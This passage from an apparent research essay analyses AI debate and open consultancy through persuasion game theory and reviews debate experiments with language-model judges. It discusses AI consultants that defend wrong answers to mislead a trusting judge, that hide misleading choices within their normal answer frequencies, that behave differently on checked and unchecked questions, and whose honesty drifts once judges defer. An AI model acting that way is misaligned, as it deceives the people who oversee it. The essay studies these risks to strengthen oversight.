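The loss can be much larger if the consultant prefers wrong verdicts and knows that the judge trusts it. It can then defend the wrong answer to every question and win every time, leaving the judge with 0% accuracy. A judge who knew this policy would be right every time by picking the other answer. So the floor depends on the judge knowing the policy, but doesn't require the consultant to be honest.

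### Whether training amounts to commitment

Some theorists treat a trained model as a committed sender. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) assume that AI developers commit to rules for how their models will converse. They say this commitment could represent fixing a model's weights and deploying it. They also assume that the user knows these rules and, based on them, makes the best use of the models.

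Fixing a language model's weights stops its policy from changing between questions, but doesn't reveal the policy to the judge. The developer has access to the weights, but nobody can yet determine from them how often the model would defend a wrong answer.

Training may also produce a different policy from the one a committed sender would choose. The prosecutor in the model reports only 3/7 of innocent defendants as guilty because he expects the judge to trust guilty reports less if more of them are false. Suppose a developer trains an AI prosecutor against a judge who has learned to convict after every guilty report and keeps doing so throughout training. The AI will learn to report guilt every time. Every defendant will be convicted, and the judge's accuracy will fall to 30%. If the judge later notices, they will ignore the reports, and the AI will get no convictions.

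Under Kamenica and Lin's definitions, the receiver in Bayesian persuasion must respond as well as possible to the sender's policy, and the sender picks the policy that gives it the highest payoff given that response. In a cheap-talk equilibrium, each must respond as well as possible to the other. Training against an unchanging judge guarantees only that the sender responds well to the judge, so the accuracy floor may fail, because it requires the judge to respond well to the sender.

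The next table compares the predictions for judges who do respond well. The first column of results assumes the sender has a fixed policy that the judge knows. The second assumes cheap talk, where the judge must work out the policy from the sender's incentives. The prior is 70% for innocence or for A, as before, and a "slight" preference is worth much less than a win.

| What the sender wants | With commitment | Without commitment |
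|---|---|---|
| A conviction | 60% convictions, 70% accuracy | No convictions, 70% accuracy |
| To win with either side | Always wins, 70–100% accuracy | Always wins, 70–100% accuracy |
| To win, with a slight preference for right verdicts | Always wins, 100% accuracy | Always wins, 70% or 100% accuracy |
| To win, with a slight preference for wrong verdicts | Always wins, 70% accuracy | Always wins, 70% accuracy |

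Like the seller with two products, a consultant that cares only about winning gains nothing by switching sides, so it doesn't need commitment. Every policy in the earlier table is also a cheap-talk equilibrium, and commitment therefore doesn't determine how informative the consultant's choice will be.

If the consultant slightly prefers right verdicts, commitment helps the judge. Without commitment, the uninformative equilibrium of cheap talk is still possible, in which the judge always picks A and the consultant therefore has to defend A to win. Kamenica and Gentzkow point out that commitment rules out this equilibrium because the sender's policy fixes what its messages mean.

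If the consultant slightly prefers wrong verdicts and the judge accepts whichever answer it defends, the consultant would have an incentive to defend the wrong answer every time. The judge would then have no reason to accept the answers it defends. The only stable outcome is for the consultant to defend A on every question and for the judge to pick A.

More generally, Kamenica and Lin showed that, apart from exceptional cases, commitment helps a sender if and only if its best policy involves randomness. The prosecutor's policy does, because it treats equally innocent defendants differently. When the receiver has two options and there are many possible states of the world, commitment has no value for about a quarter of all combinations of preferences. The senders in Kamenica and Lin's model care about the truth and the receiver's action. An open consultant also cares which side it defended,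 so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to it. But the consultant in the second row of the table fits the pattern, since it can always win without randomising.

### Learning the policy from its record

A judge who can't inspect the policy may still see how often the consultant defends each answer. In *Credible Persuasion*, Lin and Liu (2022) asked when these frequencies are enough to make the announced policy credible. In their model, the sender can secretly change its policy as long as each message still appears equally often. If the sender's payoff depends only on what the receiver does, the sender gains nothing by doing this. A prosecutor who must report guilt in exactly 60% of cases gets the same number of convictions whichever defendants he reports as guilty, so he may as well keep to the announced policy.

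They also give an example where this fails. A dealer has 30% good cars and 70% bad ones, and a buyer will buy a car only if it is at least 50% likely to be good. A dealer committed to a policy would pass all the good cars and 3/7 of the bad ones, and sell 60% of the cars. But the dealer would rather keep an unsold good car than an unsold bad one, so without that commitment the dealer can fail every good car and pass more bad ones in their place, so that 60% still pass. Buyers can foresee this, so they never buy.

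A consultant with a slight preference for wrong verdicts can make the same kind of swap. Suppose A is right on 70 questions out of 100 and B is right on the other 30. An honest consultant defends A on the 70 and B on the 30. The other consultant can defend A on the 30 questions where B is right and on 40 where A is right, and defend B on the remaining 30. It still defends A 70 times and B 30 times, but it defends the right answer on only 40 questions. To detect this, the judge has to learn the right answers to at least some questions.

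*Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (Jain and Perchet, 2024) studies a receiver who does learn the right answers afterwards. An expert gives a probability in each period, and the receiver checks whether the forecasts are calibrated. For example, it should rain on about 60% of the days with a 60% forecast of rain. The receiver acts on the forecasts as long as the expert passes this test, and the expert faces a heavy penalty for failing it.

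In their example, the weather stays the same from one day to the next with probability 80%. An honest expert forecasts an 80% chance of rain after a wet day and 20% after a dry one. An expert who forecasts 100% and 0% fails the test. But an expert can sort the days into two groups, each containing some days that follow wet days and some that follow dry ones, and forecast 60% for one group and 40% for the other. These forecasts pass because it rains on 60% of the days in the first group and 40% in the second, although they tell the receiver less than the expert knows.

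Jain and Perchet proved that when a receiver uses this test, an expert who knows the true probabilities can get the same long-run payoff as a committed sender in Bayesian persuasion. Checking the record can therefore replace commitment, but it doesn't make the expert reveal everything. The prosecutor would pass by calling each suspicious defendant 50% likely to be guilty and each of the others certainly innocent. A consultant that always defended A with a stated confidence of 70% would pass too. Even an expert who knows nothing about the process can produce calibrated forecasts, according to Jain and Perchet, who credit this result to Foster and Vohra (1998).

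For AI consultants, the test works only on questions whose answers people eventually learn. A developer could collect such questions and record how often the consultant is right when it defends A and when it defends B. This would protect the judge from overrating the consultant, if the consultant behaves the same way on questions nobody can check.

### When the judge knows the policy only some of the time

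A consultant may behave differently on real questions than it did on test questions. *Rules and Commitment in Communication* (Lizzeri, Frechette and Perego, 2019) models a sender that follows its announced policy with probability ρ and otherwise says whatever suits it after seeing the truth. The receiver can't tell whether a given message came from the policy.

In the prosecutor's case, the opportunistic message is always "guilty". Even if his announced policy were perfectly honest, he would report a share 1 − ρ of innocent defendants as guilty. The judge convicts only if this share is at most 3/7, so ρ must be at least 4/7, or about 57%. Below that, the judge learns nothing useful and acquits everyone. Above it, the prosecutor announces a policy honest enough to make up for the times he will ignore it, and still gets 60% of defendants convicted. At ρ = 80%, for example, the announced policy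 reports 2/7 of innocent defendants as guilty, so the total share of innocent defendants reported as guilty, including by opportunistic messages, is 0.8 × 2/7 + 0.2 = 3/7.

The judge's accuracy is 70% throughout, but weaker commitment can help a receiver who has more than two options. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* (Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, 2022) describes a leader who wants a firm to invest and has the central bank report on the economy, which is equally likely to be good or bad. The firm can invest a lot, a little or nothing. If the bank always follows the announced policy, the leader chooses a vague report, and the firm's expected profit is 1/4, the same as without a report. If the leader can interfere a third of the time, a vague report would no longer persuade the firm to invest a lot, so the leader orders a fully honest one, and the firm's expected profit rises to 1/3. With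 any more interference, the leader can do no better than reveal nothing, and the profit drops back to 1/4. A judge who can send difficult questions to an expert also has a third option, so some doubt about whether the consultant follows its policy might help them in the same way.

Lizzeri and colleagues tested their model on 384 students. The computer drew a ball from an urn with one red and two blue balls. The sender earned $2 if the receiver guessed red, and the receiver earned $2 for a correct guess. The sender announced a policy, then had a chance to change the message after seeing the ball. The announced policy applied 20%, 80% or 100% of the time, depending on the group. Senders could lie about the colour in half the groups and could only withhold it in the other half.

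Theory predicts that senders who can lie will reveal more as their commitment increases, because without commitment nobody would believe them. It predicts the opposite for senders who can only withhold information, because weak commitment leads to unraveling. The students' behaviour changed in the predicted direction in both cases. With full commitment, the two groups should have revealed the same amount, but senders who couldn't lie revealed more. Lizzeri and colleagues attribute part of this gap to senders who behaved as if they had no commitment. Rules against faking evidence may therefore help even where theory predicts they make no difference.

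### How much one misaligned adviser can help

The accuracy floor limits how much harm a consultant can do to a judge who knows its policy. In *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, Yachbes and Tardos (2026) looked for a limit on how much a single misaligned AI can help. In their model, a person answers n yes-or-no questions and scores a point for each correct answer. The AI knows all the answers and wants the person to say "yes" as often as possible, whatever the truth. It commits to a policy, and the person knows both the policy and the prior probability of every possible set of answers.

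Let R₀ be the person's expected score without the AI. Let R_max be the highest expected score they can get when the AI uses a policy that is best for itself. The main result is:

R_max ≤ (n + R₀)/2

The AI can thus remove at most half of the errors the person would make alone. Someone who would get 70 out of 100 questions right alone can get at most 85 right with its help. Since a person can always expect to get at least n/2 right without help, R_max is never more than 1.5 times R₀.

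The proof starts from a conflict between the two scores. On each question, the person scores a point for a correct answer and the AI scores a point if the person answers "yes", so both can score only when the true answer is "yes". Over n questions, the expected number of correct answers plus the expected number of "yes" answers therefore can't exceed n plus the expected number of questions whose true answer is "yes". This means that the limit on the person's score falls as the AI gets more "yes" answers.

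Yachbes and Tardos then describe a simple policy that gets the AI many "yes" answers. The AI draws a second set of answers at random from the prior, shows it to the person alongside the true set, and tells them that one of the two is true without saying which. The person says "yes" wherever at least one set contains a "yes", because "yes" is then at least 50% likely. The AI's best policy gets at least as many "yes" answers as this one, and combining that number with the conflict between the scores gives the bound.

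If the questions are independent, the person gains nothing. Suppose there are ten, each with a 30% chance that "yes" is right. The AI can treat every question as the prosecutor treats a defendant and get the person to answer "yes" to six on average. The person then gets an average of seven right, the same as they would alone.

The person can gain when the answers are related, because a message that makes one answer look more likely may reveal another. The AI then can't keep every doubtful question at 50/50. In an example with six related questions, the person's expected score rises from 3.1 alone to 3.9 with the AI's help, a ratio of about 1.26. The general bound allows up to 4.55, and Yachbes and Tardos don't know whether any example has a ratio closer to the limit of 1.5.

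The bound is a ceiling on the benefit, despite the word "guarantees" in the title. R_max is also the best case, since the AI may have several policies that suit it equally well and could use one that helps the person less. The person can count only on R₀, by the same argument as for the accuracy floor, and only if they know the policy. For someone relying on a single adviser with a stake in "yes", the model therefore predicts anything from no improvement to half as many errors.

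The ceiling comes from the AI's stake in one answer. It doesn't apply to an open consultant that wins equally with "yes" and "no", because that consultant could tell the whole truth without giving up any reward. Yachbes and Tardos leave competing senders and AIs that know only part of the truth to future work. *Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2016) presents a model in which competing senders tend to reveal more.

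## What a second debater adds

When a lone consultant chooses to defend A, the judge has to infer how strong the case for B is, but in debate an opponent presents that case. In the earlier example, a judge who saw a case for A worth 0.6 had to estimate B's case at 0.3 if the consultant chose its side, or 0.5 if the side was assigned. If a second debater presents the best case for B and it is worth 0.45, the judge no longer needs either estimate. The judge has then learned from an assigned debate everything they could have learned from the choice of side.

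This works only if the debaters have a reason to reveal what they know and the judge can make use of it.

### When opponents bring out the facts

Milgrom and Roberts (1986) studied the disclosure game with more than one sender. *Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2011) summarises their result, that full revelation is the only equilibrium if, whatever the truth is, some sender wants it known. Two opposed debaters with the same evidence meet this condition, because A's defender wants to show any fact that moves the judge towards A, and the same holds for B.

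An opponent also reduces the judge's need for scepticism. Suppose a text contains two quotations that favour A, with a weight of 1 each, and one that favours B, with a weight of 3. A naive judge adds up the weights of the quotations shown, without considering what is missing. A consultant assigned to A shows the two quotations for A and wins by 2 to 0. In a debate, an opponent who has read the same text shows the third quotation, and the judge picks B by 3 to 2. The judge doesn't have to infer anything from what a debater leaves out, which the players in Jin and colleagues' experiment found hard to do.

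A judge who misunderstands the evidence still gets the wrong answer. If they give B's quotation a weight of 1, they pick A by 2 to 1 even though they have seen all the evidence. A naive judge also gets the wrong answer if only A's defender found the third quotation, because A's defender doesn't want to show it. A sceptical judge who knew that A's defender had searched more thoroughly could allow for this.

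### Competing persuaders

Now suppose the senders choose their policies in advance, as in Bayesian persuasion. The prosecutor in the earlier example got 60 defendants convicted, only 30 of whom were guilty. A defence lawyer could commission a test that conclusively identifies two of the guilty. Only 28 of the remaining 58 defendants (48%) are then guilty, so the judge acquits all 58. The prosecutor could respond with a test that clears four innocent defendants. That leaves 54 defendants, of whom 28 (52%) are guilty, so the judge convicts all 54. As long as any doubt remains, one of the lawyers can gain by removing some of it, so in equilibrium the judge learns the truth about every defendant.

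Gentzkow and Kamenica give a general way to find the equilibria when each sender can run any test. The judge can end up with a given belief only if no sender would gain by revealing more at that point. A sender has nothing to gain at beliefs where their payoff touches its concave envelope. For the prosecutor, these are 0 and everything from 0.5 upwards, and for the defence lawyer, they are 1 and everything below 0.5. Only 0 and 1, the two beliefs that leave no doubt, meet the condition for both senders.

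With two or more senders, full revelation is always an equilibrium, because once one sender has revealed everything, nothing another does matters. Opposition between the senders can rule out the other equilibria, and Ravindran and Cui (2022) proved in *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games* that it usually does, even when the senders' tests are independent of each other. Each sender could reveal the whole truth, and one sender's gain is another's loss, so in equilibrium each must get exactly what full revelation would give it. With two possible states, every equilibrium is fully revealing unless all the senders are indifferent to what the judge learns.

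AI debaters can be indifferent in this way if each one's reward is the probability the judge gives its answer, which makes the payoffs linear. A judge who updates correctly will, on average, give A a probability equal to the prior whatever the debaters reveal, so neither debater can expect to gain by revealing anything. Gentzkow and Kamenica point out that any outcome is an equilibrium when payoffs are linear. Two debaters with assigned answers therefore have no reason to inform the judge under this reward, although an open consultant does.

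The logarithmic score that Michael and colleagues used is worse in this respect. If the judge stays at 50%, both debaters score −1. If the debaters reveal enough to move the judge to 90% for the right answer, the debater arguing for that answer scores −0.15 and the other scores −3.32. The average is −1.74, so both would prefer in advance to reveal nothing. These calculations assume that the judge knows the debaters' policies. If the judge doesn't hold silence against a debater, then under either score a debater that has proof of its answer gains by showing it.

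### Where competition fails

How much competition helps also depends on what each sender can reveal. Gentzkow and Kamenica call a setting Blackwell-connected if each sender, whatever the others reveal, can add enough on its own to produce any more informative outcome that the senders could produce together. They proved that colluding senders there never reveal more than competing ones, whatever their preferences. In any other setting, some preferences make collusion more informative than competition.

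In their example, two companies each sell a drug that has a 20% chance of working well for any given patient. A company can let patients find out whether its own drug works for them, or reveal nothing. Half the patients always buy the drug that looks better, and the rest buy it only if its chance of working is above 50%. The table shows the share of all patients who buy a company's drug.

| | Rival reveals nothing | Rival reveals |
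|---|---|---|
| **Company reveals nothing** | 25% | 40% |
| **Company reveals** | 20% | 34% |

Each company does better by revealing nothing, whatever its rival does, so patients learn nothing. If the companies colluded, they would both reveal and each would sell to 34% of patients instead of 25%. The problem disappears if each company can test its rival's drug, because each would then gain by exposing the other's failures.

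Two debaters who have read the same text are like companies that can test both drugs, while two AIs that each write a solution and discuss only their own are like companies that can't. Teja, Ghalme and Gujar (2026), in *Multi-Sender Bayesian Persuasion with Imperfect Information*, study senders who each know only their own part of the truth. In their model, a buyer takes the product that is more likely to be good, as long as that likelihood is at least 50%. Suppose each of two sellers has a good product 30% of the time. If both report honestly, each makes a sale 25.5% of the time. If one seller instead copies the prosecutor's policy, calling all of its good products and 3/7 of its bad ones good, it makes a sale 42% of the time against an honest rival. Teja and colleagues show that the buyer can restore honesty by committing in advance to a different, possibly random, rule for choosing.

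Debates differ from these models in two other ways. Gentzkow and Kamenica's senders act simultaneously, but debaters can take turns. A debater may then hold back a fact it would like the judge to know, because revealing it would lead to further revelations it wouldn't like. The models also assume that the judge can take in everything, so no debater can distract the judge from an opponent's point by raising irrelevant ones.

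### Models with different biases

Competition between advisers can help even when they aren't exact opposites. Collina and colleagues consider a user who can consult several AI models, each misaligned in its own way. Their main condition is that the user's utility lies approximately in the convex hull of the models' utilities. This means that some nonnegative weighted sum of the models' utilities, plus a constant, is close to the user's utility for every action and state of the world.

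In their example, drug companies build the models that a doctor consults. Each model's utility is the patient's benefit, plus a bonus if the doctor prescribes its maker's drug. Suppose there are three companies and the bonus is 0.3. Whichever of the three drugs the doctor prescribes, exactly one model gets the bonus, so the average of the three utilities is the patient's benefit plus 0.1. The biases cancel out because that 0.1 is the same for every drug.

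Collina and colleagues proved three results under this condition:

- If a perfectly aligned model could teach the user which action is best, the user does about as well with the competing models in every equilibrium.
- A user who picks better actions more often, without always picking the best, also does nearly as well, provided an aligned model could teach them roughly what each action is worth.
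- A user who evaluates all the models and then consults only the best one does nearly as well without any further assumption about who knows what.

They also checked how easily the condition might hold. They wrote 100 rewordings of a prompt describing a person's values, to simulate 100 imperfect attempts at alignment, and had a language model rate ethical scenarios under each one. The best weighted combination of these ratings matched the original ratings substantially better than any single version.

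The results don't apply when all the models share a bias. If every company's model favoured expensive drugs, no set of weights could cancel that out. The results also compare the user only with someone who has an aligned adviser, so they give no guarantee on questions that no model can answer.

Two debaters who care only about winning also fail the condition. Their rewards depend on which side the judge picks, not on whether the verdict is right, so no weighted sum of them can track accuracy. If a right verdict scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the closest approximation is a constant 0.5, which is always off by 0.5. But if each debater gets 1 for winning and an extra 0.1 whenever the verdict is right, their rewards add up to 1 for a wrong verdict and 1.2 for a right one, no matter who wins. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, since the two lawyers reveal everything although neither cares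 about the truth.

### What the choice can still add

A debater's choice of side can help the judge only on questions that an assigned debate would leave open. Suppose an assigned debate settles 60% of questions correctly and leaves the judge at 50/50 on the rest, for an overall accuracy of 80%. Now suppose one debater chooses its side and is right 84% of the time, both overall and on the unsettled questions. A judge who follows that choice on the unsettled questions will raise their overall accuracy to 93.6%.

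However, the questions that a debate can't settle are probably hard for the debater too. If all of the debater's mistakes fall on those questions, its choice is right on only 60% of them, and the judge's overall accuracy is 84%. That is 4 points higher than in a debate with assigned sides, but no higher than if the judge always accepted the debater's chosen side without a debate.

### Three ways to open the roles

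In open debate, only the protagonist's choice of side is evidence. The antagonist has to oppose whichever answer the protagonist picks, so its stance has a likelihood ratio of 1. This format gives the judge opposing arguments on every question, but the judge has to know which debater chose its side.

If both debaters choose their sides, the judge gets two pieces of evidence but hears opposing arguments only when the choices differ. Suppose the two choose independently, and each is right 84% of the time whichever answer is correct. They are both right on 0.84² = 70.6% of questions and both wrong on 0.16² = 2.6%, so they agree on 73% of questions and are right in 96.5% of those cases. Each choice has a likelihood ratio of 0.84/0.16 = 5.25, so agreement has a ratio of 5.25² = 27.6. When they disagree, the two ratios cancel out and the choices leave the judge's odds unchanged.

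A judge who follows the debaters when they agree and guesses at random when they don't is right on 70.6% + 13.4% = 84% of questions, which is no better than following one of them. With a second debater, though, the judge knows which 27% of questions are in doubt and can reserve the debate, or an expert's time, for those.

All of this depends on the debaters making different mistakes. Suppose the second debater makes the same choice as the first on some share of questions and chooses independently on the rest.

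| Share of questions with a copied choice | How often they agree | How often they are right when they agree | Likelihood ratio of agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 73% | 96.5% | 27.6 |
| 25% | 80% | 92.6% | 12.5 |
| 50% | 87% | 89.3% | 8.3 |
| 100% | 100% | 84% | 5.25 |

Two copies of one model may well be near the bottom of the table. Even different models will agree for the wrong reason if both choose whichever answer the judge already favours.

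Elasky and Nakasako tested a format in which each debater proposed its own solution to each programming task or visual puzzle. The judge could approve both solutions, one or neither. With GPT-5-mini debaters, a GPT-5-nano judge approved 90% of wrong programs after a debate, 39% after two separate consultancies and 30% when it saw only the programs. When both programs were wrong, its verdicts were right 11% of the time after a debate and 62% after the consultancies. Across 16 conditions, some with a single proposer and a critic, debate did worse than consultancy in 11 and better in one.

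Elasky and Nakasako first blamed the judge for assuming that one of two confident debaters must be right. In later work with Goyal, they traced the 90% figure to ambiguous instructions and faulty tests, after finding problems in 646 of the benchmark's 1,140 tasks. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) give another reason for dropping the format. If the judge scores each debater only on its own answer, the debaters have no incentive to engage with each other, like the drug companies that can test only their own drugs.

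The remaining way to open the roles is to let one debater propose an answer and a critic decide whether to agree. The critic sees the proposer's solution before choosing, so it only has to check the solution, which is usually easier than finding one. But seeing it first may lead the critic to repeat any mistake the proposer made.

### A critic that picks its own stance

Elasky and colleagues ran the most detailed test of this format. The proposer and the critic were copies of the same strong model, and the critic gave reasons for its stance. They then gave two rounds of speeches, and a weaker model acting as judge decided whether the solution was correct. The baseline was open consultancy, with the same proposer but no critic. The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a logic test in which the solver works out a rule from example grids and applies it to a new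 grid. The judge always saw the whole problem and the solution.

They scored the judge by macro-F1, the average of its scores for identifying correct solutions and for identifying wrong ones. This penalises a judge that approves everything. When 60.8% of solutions are correct, such a judge has an accuracy of 60.8% but a macro-F1 of only 0.378.

The next table gives the gains in points of macro-F1. The first gains column compares full debate with full consultancy. The second compares a judge who saw only the solution and the critic's opening with one who saw only the solution. The critic's lead is how much better the critic classified the solutions than a judge who saw only the solutions. It is calculated from the counts of the critic's right and wrong stances. The last column shows how often the judge did its own checking when it reached a correct verdict.

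| Debaters / judge | Task | Gain from debate | Gain from critic's opening | Critic's lead over judge | Judge checked, consultancy → debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 | 18.5 | 19 | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 | 17.7 | 18 | 88% → 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 | 14.0 | 12 | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 | −1.6 | −6 | 82% → 31% |
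| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 2.3 | 1 | 67% → 53% |

Debate helped in the top three pairings and made no significant difference in the other two. In those three, plain accuracy rose by 8 to 11 points, mainly because the judge rejected more wrong solutions. The share of all questions on which it approved a wrong solution fell by 7 to 10 points, while the share on which it rejected a correct one barely changed.

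Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps when the critic is a better classifier than the judge and the judge treats the critic's stance as a claim to check. They can't separate the effects of these two conditions because they tested only five pairings, and both conditions held in the top three and failed in the bottom two. The checking rates are also rough, because another model, Claude Opus, decided from the transcripts whether the judge had done its own work, and no human verified its labels.

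A further test supports the importance of the critic's lead. When Elasky and colleagues replaced the Qwen3.5-35B judge with the stronger Qwen3.5-122B, the gain from debate fell from 14.0 points to 3.3, because the stronger judge did much better after a consultancy but only about as well after a debate. The gain also depended on the judge's instructions, which were originally to distrust the proposer's defence and check everything itself. A simpler prompt improved the smaller judge's verdicts in consultancy and cut its gain from debate from 14.0 points to 7.3, which Elasky and colleagues regard as the more reliable estimate.

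In the three pairings where debate helped, the rebuttals made almost no difference to the verdicts. Judges who saw only the solution and the critic's opening agreed with judges who saw the full debate on 94% to 99% of questions. This result covers only models that had not been trained to debate. Kenton and colleagues found that, in debate training, an extra rebuttal partly made up for a weaker judge.

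The 2026 update by Elasky and colleagues adds mathematics problems, on which the measured benefit of debate depends on the baseline. For the gpt-oss pairing, the judge's macro-F1 was 0.750 when it saw only the solution, 0.746 after a debate and 0.682 after a consultancy. Debate scored 6 points higher than consultancy because the consultant's speeches made the judge worse, not because debate improved on the solution alone. For the larger Qwen pairing, debate scored 0.690, higher than both the solution alone at 0.641 and consultancy at 0.535.

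### The stance and the reasons given with it

The critic's opening tells the judge which stance it chose and why. The experiment can't separate the two, because no judge saw the stance without the reasons. The counts of right and wrong stances do show what the stance would have been worth on its own:

| Debaters | Likelihood ratio for "correct" if the critic agrees | Likelihood ratio for "wrong" if the critic disagrees |
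|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | 3.5 | 15 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.4 | 58 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.9 | 18 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 1.8 | 11 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 2.2 | 3.8 |

In every pairing, disagreement is stronger evidence than agreement, although the 58 for Gemini is uncertain because its critic rejected only one correct solution. Agreement is weaker evidence because the critics often missed the proposer's mistakes. Opus 4.6, for example, approved about half of the wrong solutions. In 85% to 100% of the wrong approvals reviewed, the critic had accepted the proposer's framing of the problem instead of checking it. Shared errors like this make two choosers less informative than they would be if they chose independently.

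The critic's stance alone could account for the whole gain from debate. A judge that copied it would have scored about 0.86 with the larger Qwen models, 0.90 with Gemini and 0.74 with Opus. The actual judges scored 0.83, 0.91 and 0.77 after a full debate. In their update, Elasky and colleagues suspect that the judges were mostly "rubber stamping" the critic. The judge in the larger Qwen pairing had a recall of 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. But critics tend to be wrong on harder questions, where the judge would have made more mistakes anyway. The judge and critic also came from the same model family, so they may have shared blind spots.

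Some transcripts show a judge using the debaters' reasons. In one programming task, the solution had to build a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes added up to a given total. The program rejected totals below n, but the critic pointed out that the smallest possible total is 2n − 1. The judge confirmed this, constructed an input that neither debater had tried, and found that the program failed on it. Without the critic, the same judge had checked the examples in the problem statement and approved the program.

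In one task from the gpt-oss pairing, the critic correctly warned that the program failed when n was 0. The judge dismissed the warning by citing a special case for n = 0 that the program didn't contain, and approved the solution with 99% confidence. Still, copying the critic would not have improved the judge's accuracy overall, because the critic's stances were less accurate than the judge's own verdicts from the solution alone.

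Two more conditions would help separate the effects. One group of judges could see only whether the critic agreed with the solution. Another could see an argument for or against the solution from a critic whose stance was assigned by coin toss. If judges did as well with assigned arguments, across both sides, as with a critic that chose its stance, the choice would be redundant. The critic's reasons would be redundant if judges did as well seeing only its stance as seeing its full opening.

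The critic's incentives also limit what we can learn from the results about debate between opponents, because its instructions described a collaborative review in which it could win by agreeing with a correct solution. A commenter on the update objected that this sounded more like a grader with some extra help than adversarial debate. An honest stance was the best way for this critic to follow its instructions, but a critic trained to win the judge's approval might choose its stance differently.

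## Whether the judge should count the choice as evidence

The judge's verdicts also train the AI, so the weight a judge gives to the AI's choice of side affects how the AI will choose in future. A judge who wants to be right should follow the AI's choice if it is usually correct. But once the judge reliably follows that choice, the AI gets the same reward whether or not it chooses the correct side.

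### When following the choice stops the training

Suppose again that the consultant is right 84% of the time, and that A and B are right equally often. Suppose also that a judge who read the arguments but ignored the consultant's choice would pick the right answer 65% of the time, and that the judge's mistakes are unrelated to the consultant's. The choice has a likelihood ratio of 5.25, and the judge's own reading has a ratio of 0.65/0.35 = 1.86.

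If the judge and the consultant agree, the odds on their answer are 5.25 × 1.86, or about 9.75, which is a probability of 91%. If they disagree, the odds on the consultant's answer are 5.25/1.86, or about 2.8, which is a probability of 74%. The consultant's answer is more likely to be right in both cases, so a correct Bayesian always follows the consultant and is right 84% of the time instead of 65%.

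If the judge always follows the consultant's choice, the consultant has no reason to choose well. A judge who goes by their own reading accepts right answers 65% of the time and wrong ones 35% of the time, so defending the right answer adds 30 percentage points to the consultant's win rate. That advantage disappears if the judge accepts every answer, because the consultant then wins whichever one it defends.

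If the consultant's reward is the probability the judge assigns to its answer, instead of a win or a loss, it still has some incentive to defend the right answer, but that incentive shrinks as the judge's trust grows. The table shows how much more reward, out of 100, the consultant gets by defending the right answer.

| Accuracy the judge expects of the choice | Reward for winning | Reward equal to the judge's probability |
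|---|---|---|
| 50% (choice ignored) | 30 | 9.0 |
| 60% | 30 | 8.7 |
| 84% | 0 | 5.0 |
| 95% | 0 | 1.8 |
| 99% | 0 | 0.4 |

Rewarding the consultant in log odds, which Roger calls the natural scale for convincingness, partly avoids the problem. If the judge trusts the consultant's choice, that trust adds the same bonus whichever answer the consultant defends, so the difference in reward between the two answers stays the same. But if the judge comes to report 99% for every answer the consultant defends, the rewards are equal on this scale too.

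The calculation also assumes that every reading is equally strong. In practice, some arguments contain a blunder plain enough to outweigh a ratio of 5.25, and the judge will overrule the consultant in those cases. The incentive then remains only for errors the judge can see clearly.

Without an incentive, the consultant may stay honest out of habit, or its choices may drift. Suppose it slightly prefers wrong verdicts. While the judge defers, the consultant loses no reward by defending more wrong answers. If the judge tracks the consultant's accuracy, they will stop deferring when it drops below 65%, and the reward will favour right answers again. The consultant's accuracy should settle near 65%, which leaves the judge no better off than without the choice. If the judge doesn't track accuracy, the consultant can drift until it always defends the answer it thinks is wrong, and is right only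 16% of the time. The accuracy floor for correct Bayesians doesn't protect the judge here, because it requires the judge to know the consultant's current policy.

### Scoring the argument as if a coin had picked the side

Roger anticipated this in *Open consultancy*, noting that a judge trained alongside an open consultant could come to trust it completely. The consultant would then get the maximum reward every time, and training could no longer change it. He proposes that the judge use the choice only after training. Until then, the judge scores each argument as if a coin flip had assigned the side. In the example, the training verdicts are right only 65% of the time, but they keep the 30-point incentive, and the user gets answers that are right 84% of the time.

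If the judge is a model, Roger suggests training it to score this way. The developer picks similar questions with known answers and trains a consultant to argue for randomly assigned sides, while training the judge to guess whether the defended side is correct. Because the sides are random, the judge can't improve its guesses by giving weight to which side the consultant defends. The developer then uses this judge to score open consultancy.

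A judge who is 91% sure of an answer may therefore have to report 65%, because the rest of that confidence comes from the AI's choice of side. A model trained on assigned sessions may do this easily, since it was never trained to treat the choice as evidence. But a person who knows that the consultant is usually right has to set that knowledge aside on every question.

Partly discounting the consultant's choice may not change the judge's decisions. In the example, the judge will overrule the consultant only if they give its choice a ratio below 1.86. Reducing the ratio from 5.25 to that level requires discarding at least 63% of the choice's weight, measured in log odds. A judge who discards half still gives it a ratio of 2.3 and follows the consultant every time. If the consultant is right 99% of the time, the judge has to discard 87%.

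Roger's rule also conflicts with his advice to treat an open-ended calculation as a sign of good faith. A judge trained only on assigned sessions would see few such calculations and have little chance to learn how reliably they indicate good faith.

The researcher who had explained the coin flip raised a similar concern in the comments under Roger's post. Once the model is reasonably trustworthy, someone has to keep the judge attentive and prevent "premature deferral". The researcher suggested focusing supervision on cases where the model makes mistakes, which would bring the starting odds back towards 50/50.

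Suppose the consultant answers 1,000 questions and gets 160 wrong. A warning sign, such as disagreement between two copies of the model, appears on 120 of the wrong answers and 120 of the 840 right ones. The consultant is right on half of those 240 questions. A judge who knows this has no reason to defer on them, even though the consultant chose its side.

Developers could get the same result by mixing in assigned sessions that the judge can't tell apart from open ones. If 60% of sessions are assigned, the defended answer is right in 0.4 × 84% + 0.6 × 50% = 64% of all sessions, just below the judge's own 65%. The judge can then report what they actually believe and still provide the full incentive. This works only if the consultant's arguments don't reveal whether the session is assigned or open.

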